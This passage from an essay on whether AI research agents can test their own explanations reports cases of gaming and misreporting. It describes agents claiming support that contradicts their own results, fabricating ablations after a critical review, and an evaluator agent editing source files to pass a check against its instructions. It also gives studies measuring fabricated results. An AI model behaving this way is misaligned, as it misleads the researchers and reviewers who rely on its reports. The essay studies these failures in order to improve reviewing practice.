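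The fourth test would average a branch's output over random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 units. This would remove about 96 percent of a wave 0.25 units long but only 5 percent of a wave 2 units long, so the branch would lose its fine detail and keep its coarse structure nearly intact. Applying the same shifts to both branches provides the control. If the local branch supplies the detail, averaging its output should do much more harm than averaging the global branch's.

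Researchers should make this comparison within each timestep. Fine detail matters most when little noise remains, so a branch that specialised in the last timesteps would appear to specialise in detail if the results were pooled across timesteps.

The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming the gain on the dinosaur is real. "Gain" means an improvement over the original baseline about as large as the full two-branch network's.

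| Explanation | Wider single branch | Same input to both | Constant gate | Source of fine detail | Sixteen clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The branches divide coarse and fine work | No gain | No gain | Smaller gain | The local branch in every run | Gain only when grouped |
| Mixture of experts | No gain | Gain | Smaller gain | Either branch, depending on the run | Gain in both versions |
| A larger network | Gain | Gain | Gain | No consistent division | Gain in both versions |

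The second and fourth tests separate the first two explanations best. Two identical branches with different random starting weights can develop into a mixture of experts, but which branch takes which role may then depend on chance. If the paper's explanation is right, the branch with the upscaled input must handle the fine detail every time. If giving both branches the same input removes the gain, slanted waves remain a possible cause. Feeding both x_t and Wx_t + b to the wider single branch would show whether the richer input is enough without a second branch.

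The constant gate is a limited test because the balance between the branches can still change. Each branch receives the timestep, so it can learn to scale its output up or down as denoising proceeds. If the gain remained with a constant gate, that would show that the gate is unnecessary, but the branches could still be specializing in different parts of the task. The good result with fixed weights on the dinosaur dataset has the same limitation.

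The two arrangements of clusters may also differ in difficulty. The largest gain in the generated paper came on the dinosaur, which has both smooth and sharp features, as expected if the claimed mechanism is right. But the dinosaur was also by far the hardest shape for the baseline, so a larger network had the most room to improve there. Researchers should adjust the training time until the baseline does about equally well on both arrangements, then use that training time for every network.

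These tests would take little computation. The two apparent repeats on the dinosaur suggest a standard deviation of roughly 0.115 between runs, though an estimate from two runs is very uncertain. With 30 runs per version, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.127 from none. Training the baseline, the full network and the first three test versions 30 times each on the dinosaur would take about three hours on one processor. Yamada and colleagues report that the system could run up to five experiments per idea, each for up to two hours. Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of fair controls to the limited number of experiments they could run, but these controls would have fitted within the limits.

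### What the 2026 publication adds

Sakana AI announced that *Nature* had published a paper on the system. In it, Yamada and colleagues describe the two-branch case again and likewise conclude that the explanation needs more rigorous investigation, but they report no new experiment on it.

They also repeat the description of the coding slip, but print different code beside it. In this version, W expands the two coordinates to 256 numbers, and the local branch uses all of them. The coordinates get no sinusoidal embedding, so W feeds directly into another linear layer. Two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single one can, so the local branch can represent exactly the same functions of position as a branch without upscaling. The argument that longer rows might supply finer waves applies only to the code printed in 2024. Anyone who runs the tests should first establish which code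 produced the published results.

The publication also describes a newer version of the system that works without a template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) had criticised the first version's experiments as "linear and shallow". The newer system runs experiments in four stages, the last for ablations, and can repeat an experiment with different random seeds to calculate a mean and standard deviation. Repeats would probably have exposed the large variation on the dinosaur. Ablations would have shown whether the gate and the second branch matter, but not whether one branch does the coarse work and the other the fine work. In the 2026 publication, Yamada and colleagues still list failure to control for parameter count and computation among the system's common faults.

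The new reviewing program is stricter. It gives Claude Sonnet 3.5's diffusion papers an average score of 2.97 and a highest score of 4, compared with 3.82 and 6 from the old program. The lower scores don't show that the new program is better at recognising an unsupported explanation.

One of three papers from the newer system scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. The paper tested whether a penalty on large differences between the embeddings of successive inputs would help a network combine what it has learned in new ways. The penalty didn't help, so there was no gain to explain. In their own review, Yamada and colleagues still said a primary weakness was that the paper didn't explain why the penalty should have worked.

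## Whether AI research agents can test their own explanations

The AI Scientist proposed the two-branch network and explained its success, but never tested the explanation. More recent AI research agents, programs in which a language model plans and runs experiments over many steps, have far more time and computing power. To test its own explanation, an agent must plan a suitable control, run it, interpret the result correctly, and give up the explanation if the control contradicts it. An agent can be good at some of these tasks and bad at others, and most studies cover only one or two.

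### Planning the control

AblationBench (Abramovich and Chechik) measures how well language models plan ablations, using two tasks. In the author task, the model reads a paper through the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. A proposal counts as correct if the paper's authors made a similar kind of change to the same component. In the reviewer task, the model reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, each of which counts as correct if a reviewer asked for it. Three of the tested models vote on whether each proposal matches. Their majority vote agrees moderately well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

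The best model found an average of 38 percent of the ablations across the two tasks. Ten doctoral students also did the author task, each for one paper in their own field. They found 77 percent of the authors' ablations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63 percent on the same papers. Of the students' proposals, 62 percent matched a real ablation, compared with 36 percent of the model's. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may have closed the gap.

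The models were better at proposing to remove a component than to modify it. They also tended to vary numerical settings instead of isolating the core of a method. Both weaknesses would make it harder to design a placebo control, which has to modify the core of the method.

A model could do well on AblationBench without being able to design a mechanism test. If the benchmark included the 2015 batch normalization paper, a model might score well by proposing to remove each component in turn, though the results would show only which components matter. It would get no credit for proposing to add noise after the normalization layers, because Ioffe and Szegedy didn't run that experiment. Abramovich and Chechik acknowledge that a proposal can be useful even if it is missing from their answer key.

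Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, came closer to measuring whether agents can test their own explanations. They gave three agent systems the central claims of 16 papers on the internal workings of AI models, but not the papers. Each system had to design and run its own experiments. Three human experts then judged, among other things, whether the systems used real interventions to test causal claims and included appropriate controls. The group's own system, also called Mechanist, scored 83 percent for experimental design and 92 percent for execution. Across the four areas assessed, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist, and a version of The AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower.

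Recent agents can therefore often plan a reasonable test when someone gives them a claim. But all the claims came from published papers, and the score partly depended on whether the agent's conclusion agreed with the paper or plausibly explained the difference. An agent that tends to confirm whatever it is given would lose few points. Including some claims known to be false would test whether agents can reject them.

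### Running the experiment and reading the result

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked agents' conclusions by rerunning their code. They examined 30 projects on the internal workings of neural networks. Agents produced 20 of them, 10 replicating published findings and 10 investigating open questions, and human researchers wrote the rest. An evaluation program called MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code, compared each project's plan, code and report, repeated the experiments, and completed a pass-or-fail checklist.

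Several of the projects looked for a *circuit*, a small set of internal components that produces a particular behaviour. One agent replicated a study of how a language model identifies which person in a sentence receives something. The circuit it found retained −4.2 percent of the full model's performance. A circuit that explained the behaviour should retain most of it, but the agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis.

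Another agent investigated how models handle unanswerable questions. It compared the effect of disabling its proposed circuit with that of disabling random components, which is an appropriate control. Disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as disabling random components, but the agent still claimed that the circuit was important, contradicting its own result.

Bai and colleagues suspect that some agents remembered the published conclusion and reported it regardless of their own results. This could explain the first case, a replication, but is less plausible for the second, which was an open question.

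Other reports misdescribed the experiment. One agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. MechEvalAgent used all the examples and got 0.72. The shortcut happened to make the result look worse, but a reader of the report could not have known about it.

In 23.3 percent of the projects, the code did not match the plan, and the same share drew conclusions without sufficient justification. The most common consistency problem was a missing test of statistical significance. More than 90 percent of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but many of these failures were mundane, such as missing software packages. The figures combine agents' and humans' projects, so they don't show that agents make more mistakes than people. MechEvalAgent ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which raises the totals.

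Three of the study's authors assessed the projects with the same checklist, one person per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80 percent of items. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found, and 51 that they did not. Evaluators that could not run the code agreed with the humans only about 45 percent of the time. Much of MechEvalAgent's value therefore seems to come from running the code. In one error that only the humans caught, an agent presented a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over several tasks when the figure came from translation alone.

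An agent can therefore find many of the errors another agent makes in interpreting its own results. But evaluators need controls too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files.

### Giving up an explanation

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions whose answers were not yet public, the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original submissions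 then reviewed the agents' papers, a design that Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*. The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems themselves. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to support a better story. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

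The agents gave up hypotheses too easily. The one working on tabular data considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector could gain an advantage by using the model's internal signals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none would work. The agent's own reviewing program had made the same objection.

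Such evidence can be very weak. Suppose an approach really improves a score by 2 points, but the experiment is so small that its standard error is also 2 points. A test at the usual 5 percent level would detect the improvement only 17 percent of the time. An agent that tested six such approaches independently would have about a one in three chance of finding no significant improvement in any of them, even though all six work.

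Criticism rarely led the agents to design better experiments. Their reviewing program never recommended acceptance across 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A caveat is reasonable if a researcher can't fix the problem, but both agents finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their external reviewing tools and cited its favourable review in their final reports.

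Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. This agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, but its experiments were again too small. It spent most of its money trying different hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

In both this study and the one by Bai and colleagues, agents misjudged how much a result should change their conclusions. The findings seem to conflict at first because the agents in Bai and colleagues' study kept claims that the evidence contradicted. A falsifier written before the experiment could help with both problems if it specified the experiment's size as well as the result that would count against the claim.

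The shadow evaluations are small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have encouraged them to present negative results as findings. Neither question was about why a change improves performance, so the study is only indirect evidence about how agents treat mechanism claims.

### Storing hypotheses and tracking confidence

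Some systems make hypotheses an explicit part of the agent's procedure. HypoExplore, which Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, designs image classifiers and keeps a list of hypotheses about what makes them work. To enter the list, a hypothesis must pass a check that it is specific, falsifiable, new and usable. It starts with a confidence c of 0.5, which the system updates after each relevant experiment:

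c ← c + ηw(1 − c) if the evidence supports the hypothesis

c ← c − ηwc if the evidence contradicts it

Here w is the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1, and η is 0.2. One supporting result at full strength raises confidence to 0.6, a second to 0.68 and a third to 0.744. Koo and colleagues report a confidence of 0.830 for a hypothesis with three supporting results and none against it, which is higher than these settings allow.

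HypoExplore's best classifier reached 94.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Versions without the hypothesis list, or without the procedure for choosing which hypothesis to test, were less accurate. This is evidence that the list helps the system find accurate classifiers, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses are true.

The system confirmed 19 of the 117 hypotheses, refuted 3 and left 95 undecided. According to the hypothesis behind the best classifier, a few learned vectors stop the network from relying too much on texture by collecting information from the whole image and sending it back. This hypothesis had a confidence score of only 0.601, with three results for it and two against. Koo and colleagues discuss it among the confirmed hypotheses, although their threshold for confirmation is 0.7.

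They also tested whether confidence predicts the result of the next experiment. Each hypothesis predicts whether a design choice will raise or lower accuracy relative to the previous network. These predictions were right 58 percent of the time when confidence was between 0.25 and 0.5, 65 percent between 0.5 and 0.75, and 80 percent above 0.75. The top group contains only 30 predictions and the bottom group 24, so the trend is suggestive but not conclusive.

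Koo and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50 percent, which is probably too low. Figures from their separate analysis imply that applying a hypothesis improved accuracy about 62 percent of the time on average. If most hypotheses predict an improvement, always predicting improvement would be right about as often as the two less confident groups.

The test also measures only whether accuracy rises or falls. The learned vectors could improve accuracy, as predicted, without making the network rely less on texture. To test the mechanism, the system would have to measure the network's reliance on texture, for instance by showing it images of cats with elephant-skin texture, and then intervene on that reliance.

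### Feedback about mechanisms

In *RecRSI*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that improves recommendation algorithms. Each hypothesis includes a reference design, a proposed change, a reason for the change and an expected observation. Four roles propose experiments, and one of them, the Falsification Designer, looks for experiments that would distinguish between explanations. After each experiment, the system records the result with the hypothesis and the parts of the design that stayed the same.

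One of its runs included a real mechanism test. In round 2, the system added a training-loss term that pushes the scores of items a user chose above those of other items. In round 3, it tested whether this term helped by separating chosen items from the others or just by emphasising difficult examples. In a supplying intervention, it replaced the term with a loss that emphasises difficult examples directly. NDCG@5, which measures how well the top five recommendations are ranked, fell from 0.3705 to 0.3438. This is evidence that emphasising difficult examples is not enough to produce the gain, though the new loss may have provided the wrong kind of emphasis.

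The system then restored the term from round 2 and changed how it scores items, which raised NDCG@5 to 0.4097. This was sensible if the aim was a higher score, but it did not test whether separation caused the earlier gain.

Gan and colleagues ran an ablation study of the system itself on four datasets. The table shows the average improvement in NDCG@5 over the initial algorithm.

| Version of the system | Improvement (%) |
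|---|---|
| Full system | 5.68 |
| Four general roles instead of specialised ones | 5.64 |
| Design rules as advice in the prompt, not enforced | 5.46 |
| General summary instead of mechanism feedback | 5.19 |
| Advice in the prompt and general summary | 5.58 |

Replacing the specialised roles, including the Falsification Designer, reduced the improvement by only 0.04 points. Even the largest difference in the table, 0.49 points, may be due to chance. The variation in final scores between repeated searches in the main experiment suggests that an average over four datasets has a standard error of about 1.4 points with one search per dataset, or 0.8 with three.

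In a second, more tightly controlled experiment, Gan and colleagues paused the system at ten decision points and gave it different kinds of feedback on the same history. The next algorithm was better with mechanism feedback than with a general summary in seven cases, equally good in two and worse in one. If the two kinds of feedback were equally useful, a result at least this lopsided among the eight cases that were not ties would occur about 7 percent of the time.

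All these comparisons measure the quality of the algorithms, not of the explanations. Better explanations might well lead to better choices, but so might a good record of which combinations worked. A more direct test would be to withhold a set of control experiments from the system, ask it to predict their results from its stored explanations, and then run them. If mechanism feedback improves the explanations, it should make these predictions more accurate.

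### Verification before acceptance

In Mechanist, a separate verification agent checks whether the data and metrics are reliable and whether each reported result comes from a completed experiment. If the results support a conclusion, the agent repeats the test with other methods, datasets or models. If the conclusion isn't reliable and robust, another agent sends the hypothesis or experiment back for revision, and the cycle continues until a conclusion passes or the revision budget runs out.

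Repeated revision makes a false conclusion more likely to pass by luck. If the chance is 5 percent on one attempt, it rises to 19 percent over four independent attempts. The additional robustness checks reduce this risk, but the final report should still state how many hypotheses and experiments came before the one that passed.

The comparison on 16 papers assessed the quality of experiments and conclusions, so it comes closer than the tests of RecRSI to measuring whether explanations improved. But it compared whole systems, and Mechanist has both a verification agent and a library of 32 methods for studying neural networks, so its lead could come from either or both. Removing only the verification agent and asking the same experts to score the results would separate their effects. Wang and colleagues did remove the system's database of earlier research, but they measured only how this affected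 the variety of its hypotheses.

In one of its own investigations, the agent system Mechanist studied how language models answer when a prompt attributes a false belief to someone, for example that antibiotics treat malaria. The model has to answer correctly both when asked for the fact and when asked what the person believes. Mechanist looked for the *attention heads* (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that matter for each kind of answer.

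In the small model Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the belief to 100 percent. The model became only slightly worse at predicting text in general, and disabling random heads had little effect. Mechanist thus ran a breaking intervention with a reasonable control. It concluded that the model has separate heads for its own knowledge and for other people's beliefs.

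The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which some heads favour an answer mentioned in the prompt and others favour one remembered from training. Disabling the second kind would make the model give the answer mentioned in the prompt, which is always correct when the question is about the person's belief. A suitable control would mention antibiotics without attributing a belief to anyone, for example by saying that the person takes them for a sore throat. If the same heads affect the answer to the malaria question in the same way, they probably aren't specific to beliefs.

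### When transfer tests an explanation

Wang and colleagues also report that Mechanist found such heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, a different model family. Repeating an intervention in other models tests an explanation, but here the simpler explanation would predict the same result.

Transferring only the improved system is a weaker test of the explanation. Koo and colleagues trained their best network on two harder image datasets, where it came within 0.4 points of a hand-designed network almost three times its size. This shows that the design is useful beyond CIFAR-10, but it is no evidence that the design works by reducing reliance on texture.

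The same limit applies to automated research with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The project judged methods by the performance of the models they produced. If a winning method also improved other models, that would show that it generalises, but not why it works.

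Trying an improvement on new data tests the agent's explanation only if the agent predicts beforehand where the improvement will fail. For example, if HypoExplore's learned vectors help by reducing reliance on texture, they should stop helping on images of fabrics or minerals, where texture distinguishes the categories.

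## What reviewers could require of an AI proposer

When an AI agent proposes a change inside a laboratory, the reviewer is usually an engineer who can run the code on the laboratory's machines. A conference referee reads a finished paper, often months after the experiments, and may have neither the code nor the processors to repeat them. Either reviewer can accept a change without accepting its explanation, but they can judge the explanation only if an experiment could contradict it. Recent agents can often plan such an experiment when asked, but they tend to misinterpret the result, so reviewers should settle in advance what each possible result would mean.

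### A record filed before the runs

A reviewer could require the agent to file a short record before the runs that test its explanation. The record below is a proposal, not an existing standard, and its numbers are invented. In the example, an agent is training a classifier to identify machine parts in photographs. It adds random cropping, which cuts a randomly placed region out of each training photograph and enlarges it to full size. In trial runs, accuracy rises from 90.0 to 90.8 percent. The agent explains that parts now appear in more varied positions, so the classifier depends less on where a part lies in the picture.

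| Entry | What the agent files |
|---|---|
| Change | Random crops covering 90 percent of the width and height of each training photograph |
| Intermediate quantity and its measurement | Position dependence: the share of test photographs that get a different label after a shift of 10 pixels |
| Expected direction and size | Position dependence falls from 12 percent to 6 or less, and accuracy rises by 0.8 points |
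| Breaking intervention | After cropping, move every training photograph so that the part lies exactly in the middle |
| Disturbance control | Centre the parts in the same way, but without cropping |
| Predicted failure case | Catalogue photographs, where every part already lies in the middle: a gain close to zero |
| Falsifier | With centred parts and 8 runs per version, cropping still raises accuracy by 0.4 points or more |

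Suppose accuracy with centred parts is 88.6 percent without cropping and 89.3 percent with it. Centring has lowered both scores, but cropping still adds 0.7 points, so the agent must withdraw its explanation. The laboratory can keep the cropping, which works as well as before. But it no longer has a good reason to pay for new photographs with parts in more varied positions, which the explanation would have justified. Cropping may help because enlarged parts show more detail, and the agent can file a new record for that claim.

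The agent should also measure position dependence in all four versions. If the network trained on cropped and centred photographs still depended less on position than its control, centring would not have disabled the mechanism, and the surviving gain would be little evidence for or against the explanation.

A prediction that accuracy will rise is easy to get right, so reviewers could require the agent to state how large a rise it expects. They could also require it to state the number of runs, which keeps it from doing too few.

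### How many runs the test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between runs that differ only in their random seed, and δ the true difference between two versions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, each version needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent chance. If σ is 0.4 points, detecting a difference of 0.8 points takes about 4 runs per version, and detecting 0.4 points takes about 16.

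The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed in small experiments because it treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the same runs, so with 4 runs per version it would detect the 0.8-point difference only about 65 percent of the time. It needs 6 runs per version to exceed 80 percent. For the 0.4-point difference, it needs 17 instead of 16.

Testing the explanation takes more runs than testing the gain because it compares two gains, each of which is a difference between two noisy averages. This doubles the required number of runs per version to about 32σ²/δ², where δ is now the amount by which the gain should shrink. If the whole gain of 0.8 points should disappear, the four versions need 8 runs each, or 32 in total. If only half of it should disappear, they need 32 each, or 128 in total. When an explanation claims to account for "part of" a gain, reviewers should ask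 how large a part, because a smaller part takes more runs to test.

With 8 runs per version, each measured gain has a standard error of 0.2 points. If cropping has no effect once the parts are centred, the measured gain will still reach 0.4 points by chance about 2 percent of the time. If the full 0.8-point gain remains, the measured gain will fall below 0.4 points equally often. The falsifier in the record therefore has about the same error rate in both cases.

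The trial runs an agent uses to choose a change should not count towards the test of that change. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes, compares each with its own baseline run, and reports the best. With σ at 0.4, the best of the 20 will show a gain of about 1.1 points on average, by luck alone. Reviewers should ask how many changes the agent tried and require new runs with new seeds.

For a network that trains in ten minutes, 32 runs take a little over five hours on one processor. For a large language model, 32 runs are not feasible. The agent can test the explanation on a smaller model instead, but it should limit the claim to models of that size, since the effect of filler tokens in chain-of-thought prompting can differ between models. The agent needs to test only the explanations that people will rely on. If it used 300 runs to find one good change, another 32 would add about a tenth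 to the total.

### Three published proposals

Three recent papers propose standards for this kind of evidence. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate for claims about the internal workings of networks:

- **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the mechanism and register it before generating the test data. Then test it on models that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
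- **Intervene.** Alter the mechanism inside the network, with controls, and vary the strength of the intervention to see whether the effect varies with it.
- **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, which are simple neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time. It rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which is encouraging because a procedure that approves almost everything is useless. In a blind test on 300 new models, 97.8 percent of the positive predictions were correct, and the predictions identified 92.0 percent of the positive cases. Interventions on the proposed mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases.

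However, this is a single trial by the procedure's inventor, on networks that take little enough compute to train by the hundred. It also concerned a mechanism inside a network, not the reason a change improves performance. The record above could usefully include tests that vary the strength of the intervention. For example, if the agent moved each part only halfway to the middle, the gain from cropping should shrink but not disappear.

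Eftekharizadeh requires a separate control for each type of inference. The table lists three kinds of evidence that a model uses a particular piece of information, such as a hint in the prompt.

| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Equally important components of the same type in the same layer |
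| Copying internal activity from another run changes the output | Any foreign activity would change it | Activity from a run with a different hint, or with neutral text |
| A direction in the internal activity predicts the hint | The model stores the hint but doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

Reviewers could require researchers to count only the part of an effect that exceeds the control's effect. Researchers would also have to fix their methods and decision rules before looking at the test data, analyse each test set only once, and report the actual size of their interventions.

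Eftekharizadeh applied this standard to four language models. In three of them, every favourable result failed its control. One result in the fourth model passed, but the intervention and its control differed in size, and the comparison changed two things at once. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both alternative explanations instead of tightening the rule afterwards. These results show that the standard can reject weak evidence, but not yet that it can confirm a true mechanism.

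In the cropping example, centring a photograph leaves blank margins, which might hurt the network trained on crops more than the other network. As a similar control, the agent could add equally wide margins without moving the parts. If the gain survived the added margins but not the centring, the margins would be unlikely to explain its loss.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a broader standard for claims that agents derive from existing data. Authors would have to submit every result with their best attempt to refute it, including alternative explanations and checks that the conclusion should fail if it is an artefact. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use an agent to attack the main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but that agents can now attempt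 a refutation almost as easily as they produce the original analysis.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents find support for a conclusion. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no relationship, and both succeeded. The first agent found that the depression score was 0.0045 points lower for each additional unit of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The second found that it was 0.0005 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060.

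The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. The second agent chose an analysis less than half as precise, which made "no evidence of an association" easier to reach. An agent could likewise make a falsifier less likely to be met by running an imprecise experiment, which is another reason to fix the number of runs in advance.

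Fa and Culjak have not tried the full standard. The closest attempt they cite is POPPER, a 2025 program by Huang and colleagues that designs a sequence of tests to refute a hypothesis while limiting the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it analyses only existing databases. Agents that work on machine learning have an advantage because they can retrain the network under new conditions.

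None of the three proposals makes a predicted failure case one of its main requirements. Bugaud's last stage comes closest, but it tests whether the claim holds in new conditions and does not require a prediction of where the change should stop working.

### What NeurIPS and ICML ask for

The current reviewer instructions of two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, do not mention breaking interventions, controls for them or falsifiers. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether claims are "well supported", for example by theory or experiments. ICML (2026) comes closer to requiring such tests, telling reviewers that their work may include "checking whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments".

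A referee can still ask for a mechanism test under these rules if the explanation is one of the paper's central claims. ICML's form has a section for questions to the authors, where referees should explain how the possible answers would change their evaluation. A referee could use it to name a control experiment and say which result would lower the score. But the discussion lasts only about two weeks, and 32 ten-hour runs on one machine would take more than 13 days, so a record filed before submission would be much more practical.

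NeurIPS is also running a randomized experiment in which some reviewers can consult a language model, with either minimal or structured guidance. Adding the record's entries to the structured guidance would be an easy way to find out whether reviewers then ask for better tests.

Referees may also value improvements more than refutations. Bowers, a University of Bristol psychologist who writes about the failures of neural networks, quotes referees and editors from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. They criticised his group's papers for identifying a problem without solving it, and one ICML referee refused to upgrade a critical recommendation for this reason. Bowers is complaining about his own rejections, so his examples don't show how common this attitude is. But if it is common, an agent that learns from referees' decisions will learn to avoid tests that could refute its explanation.

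NeurIPS now accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, without requiring them to offer a fix for the problem. This answers part of Bowers's complaint. However, the result must contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. A paper refuting an agent's explanation for a 0.8-point gain would rarely qualify. The refutation is more useful in the record itself, where anyone considering the change will see it. A laboratory can also give an agent the same credit for a well-tested explanation whether the tests support or refute it.

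### Experiments that never took place

Asking an AI proposer for more evidence can lead it to invent some. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, and writes a new paper about it. A second program then reviews the draft. When the review criticised the draft for having too few ablations, the writing agent often made up ablations, and the review score rose.

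Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data or results, but it continued to do so. Giving it detailed, well-organised summaries of the real experiments helped more. Similarly, *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's average hallucination score fell from 9.8 to 2.3 when it received a longer overview of the research. But even with both the instruction and the summaries, two of the three papers that Miyai and colleagues selected for publication described experiments that the system had never run.

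Some drafts that scored higher than the selected paper contained more invented numbers and claims. The reviewing program could not have noticed these, because it read only the papers. The writing agent also sometimes gave plausible but groundless explanations when the new method did better in a table.

Even a real gain in the score can come from a mistake. One project aimed to detect images from unfamiliar categories. The standard evaluation code processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent's method adjusted each image's score using the average of its batch, which depends on the type of images in the batch. Human experts recognise this as invalid. A reviewer without their experience could have found the error by mixing both types in each batch, because a valid method should work just as well on mixed batches.

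*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measures how common such problems are. Their program extracts every numerical result from a paper, compares it with the code and stored logs, and runs the code if necessary. It counts a result as a fabrication if the code doesn't do what the paper describes or produces a different number, so honest mistakes, such as an incorrect formula, also count. In one clear case, a paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent, but the code had set the rate to 85 percent and added random noise.

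The program examined 6,978 results from 144 papers by AI systems. It confirmed 50.0 percent of them, classified 21.2 percent as fabrications, and could not verify the rest. The table shows the share of papers with at least one fabrication.

| Source of the papers | Papers with a fabrication (%) |
|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 43.3 |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 50.0 |
| Agents4Science conference (2025), accepted | 59.3 |
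| Agents4Science conference (2025), rejected | 81.5 |
| FARS (2026) | 10.0 |

Agents4Science is a conference for papers with AI systems as main authors, although people could help. FARS, the newest system, did much better than the others, and 0.4 percent of its individual results were fabricated. The difference may reflect better models, but the systems also differ in their tasks and design.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications the program reported in a sample of 30 papers. Nobody checked how many it missed, so the true fabrication rates may be higher. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science had raised concerns about only 13.8 percent of the fabrications the program found there.

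### Logs, reruns and a test the proposer did not choose

These findings suggest that reviewers need the complete logs and the code as well as the paper. Complete logs would expose results that an agent made up or copied incorrectly. Of the 206 cases in which Chen and colleagues found a wrong number, 86 percent contradicted a stored log or result file. But such cases make up only about an eighth of the fabrications. In most of the others, the code ran a different experiment from the one in the paper, so the log could still match the paper. Reviewers, or a program they use, therefore also have to read and run the code.

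*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a similar problem in a single conversation from September 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 correctly reported tables from an experiment's result files but made three unsupported claims about the experiment and its design. The researcher noticed inconsistencies in Fable 5's account of the design, challenged them, and then checked the original documents.

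*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. The program lists a paper's claims, checks them against the literature and the code, and runs the code for claims that need it. A result counts as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. The program may repair a broken installation but not alter the experiment. It leaves the decision about the paper to the human reviewer.

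On 300 papers, the program wrongly approved 6.8 percent of the claims that human annotators had found flawed or questionable. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the same instructions, wrongly approved 15.3 percent. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers with the program's reports found an average of 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without them, and spent 74 percent less time.

The program has an hour per paper, so it retrains a network only for central claims and only if the budget allows. In a test with 32 training runs, each run would get less than two minutes. That might be enough for the two-branch denoising network, but not for a language model. For larger models, conference referees would have to rely on logs, while a laboratory could rerun part of the test.

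Rerunning an experiment also can't show that it was the right experiment to run. Chen and colleagues illustrate their program with several results, including a KL divergence of 0.354, the same baseline score that the two-branch paper reports for the circle. Confirming this number wouldn't show whether one branch handles coarse structure and the other fine detail. FactReview checks whether authors have ablated key components, but an ablation wouldn't answer that question either.

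An agent that chooses its own tests can choose ones it expects to pass, perhaps without intending to mislead. Someone else should therefore choose at least one test after the agent files its record. In the cropping example, the reviewer might ask for random shifts instead of crops. Shifts vary the position of the parts without enlarging them, so they should reproduce most of the gain if the agent's explanation is right. The reviewer could also keep a dataset secret and use it as the predicted failure case.

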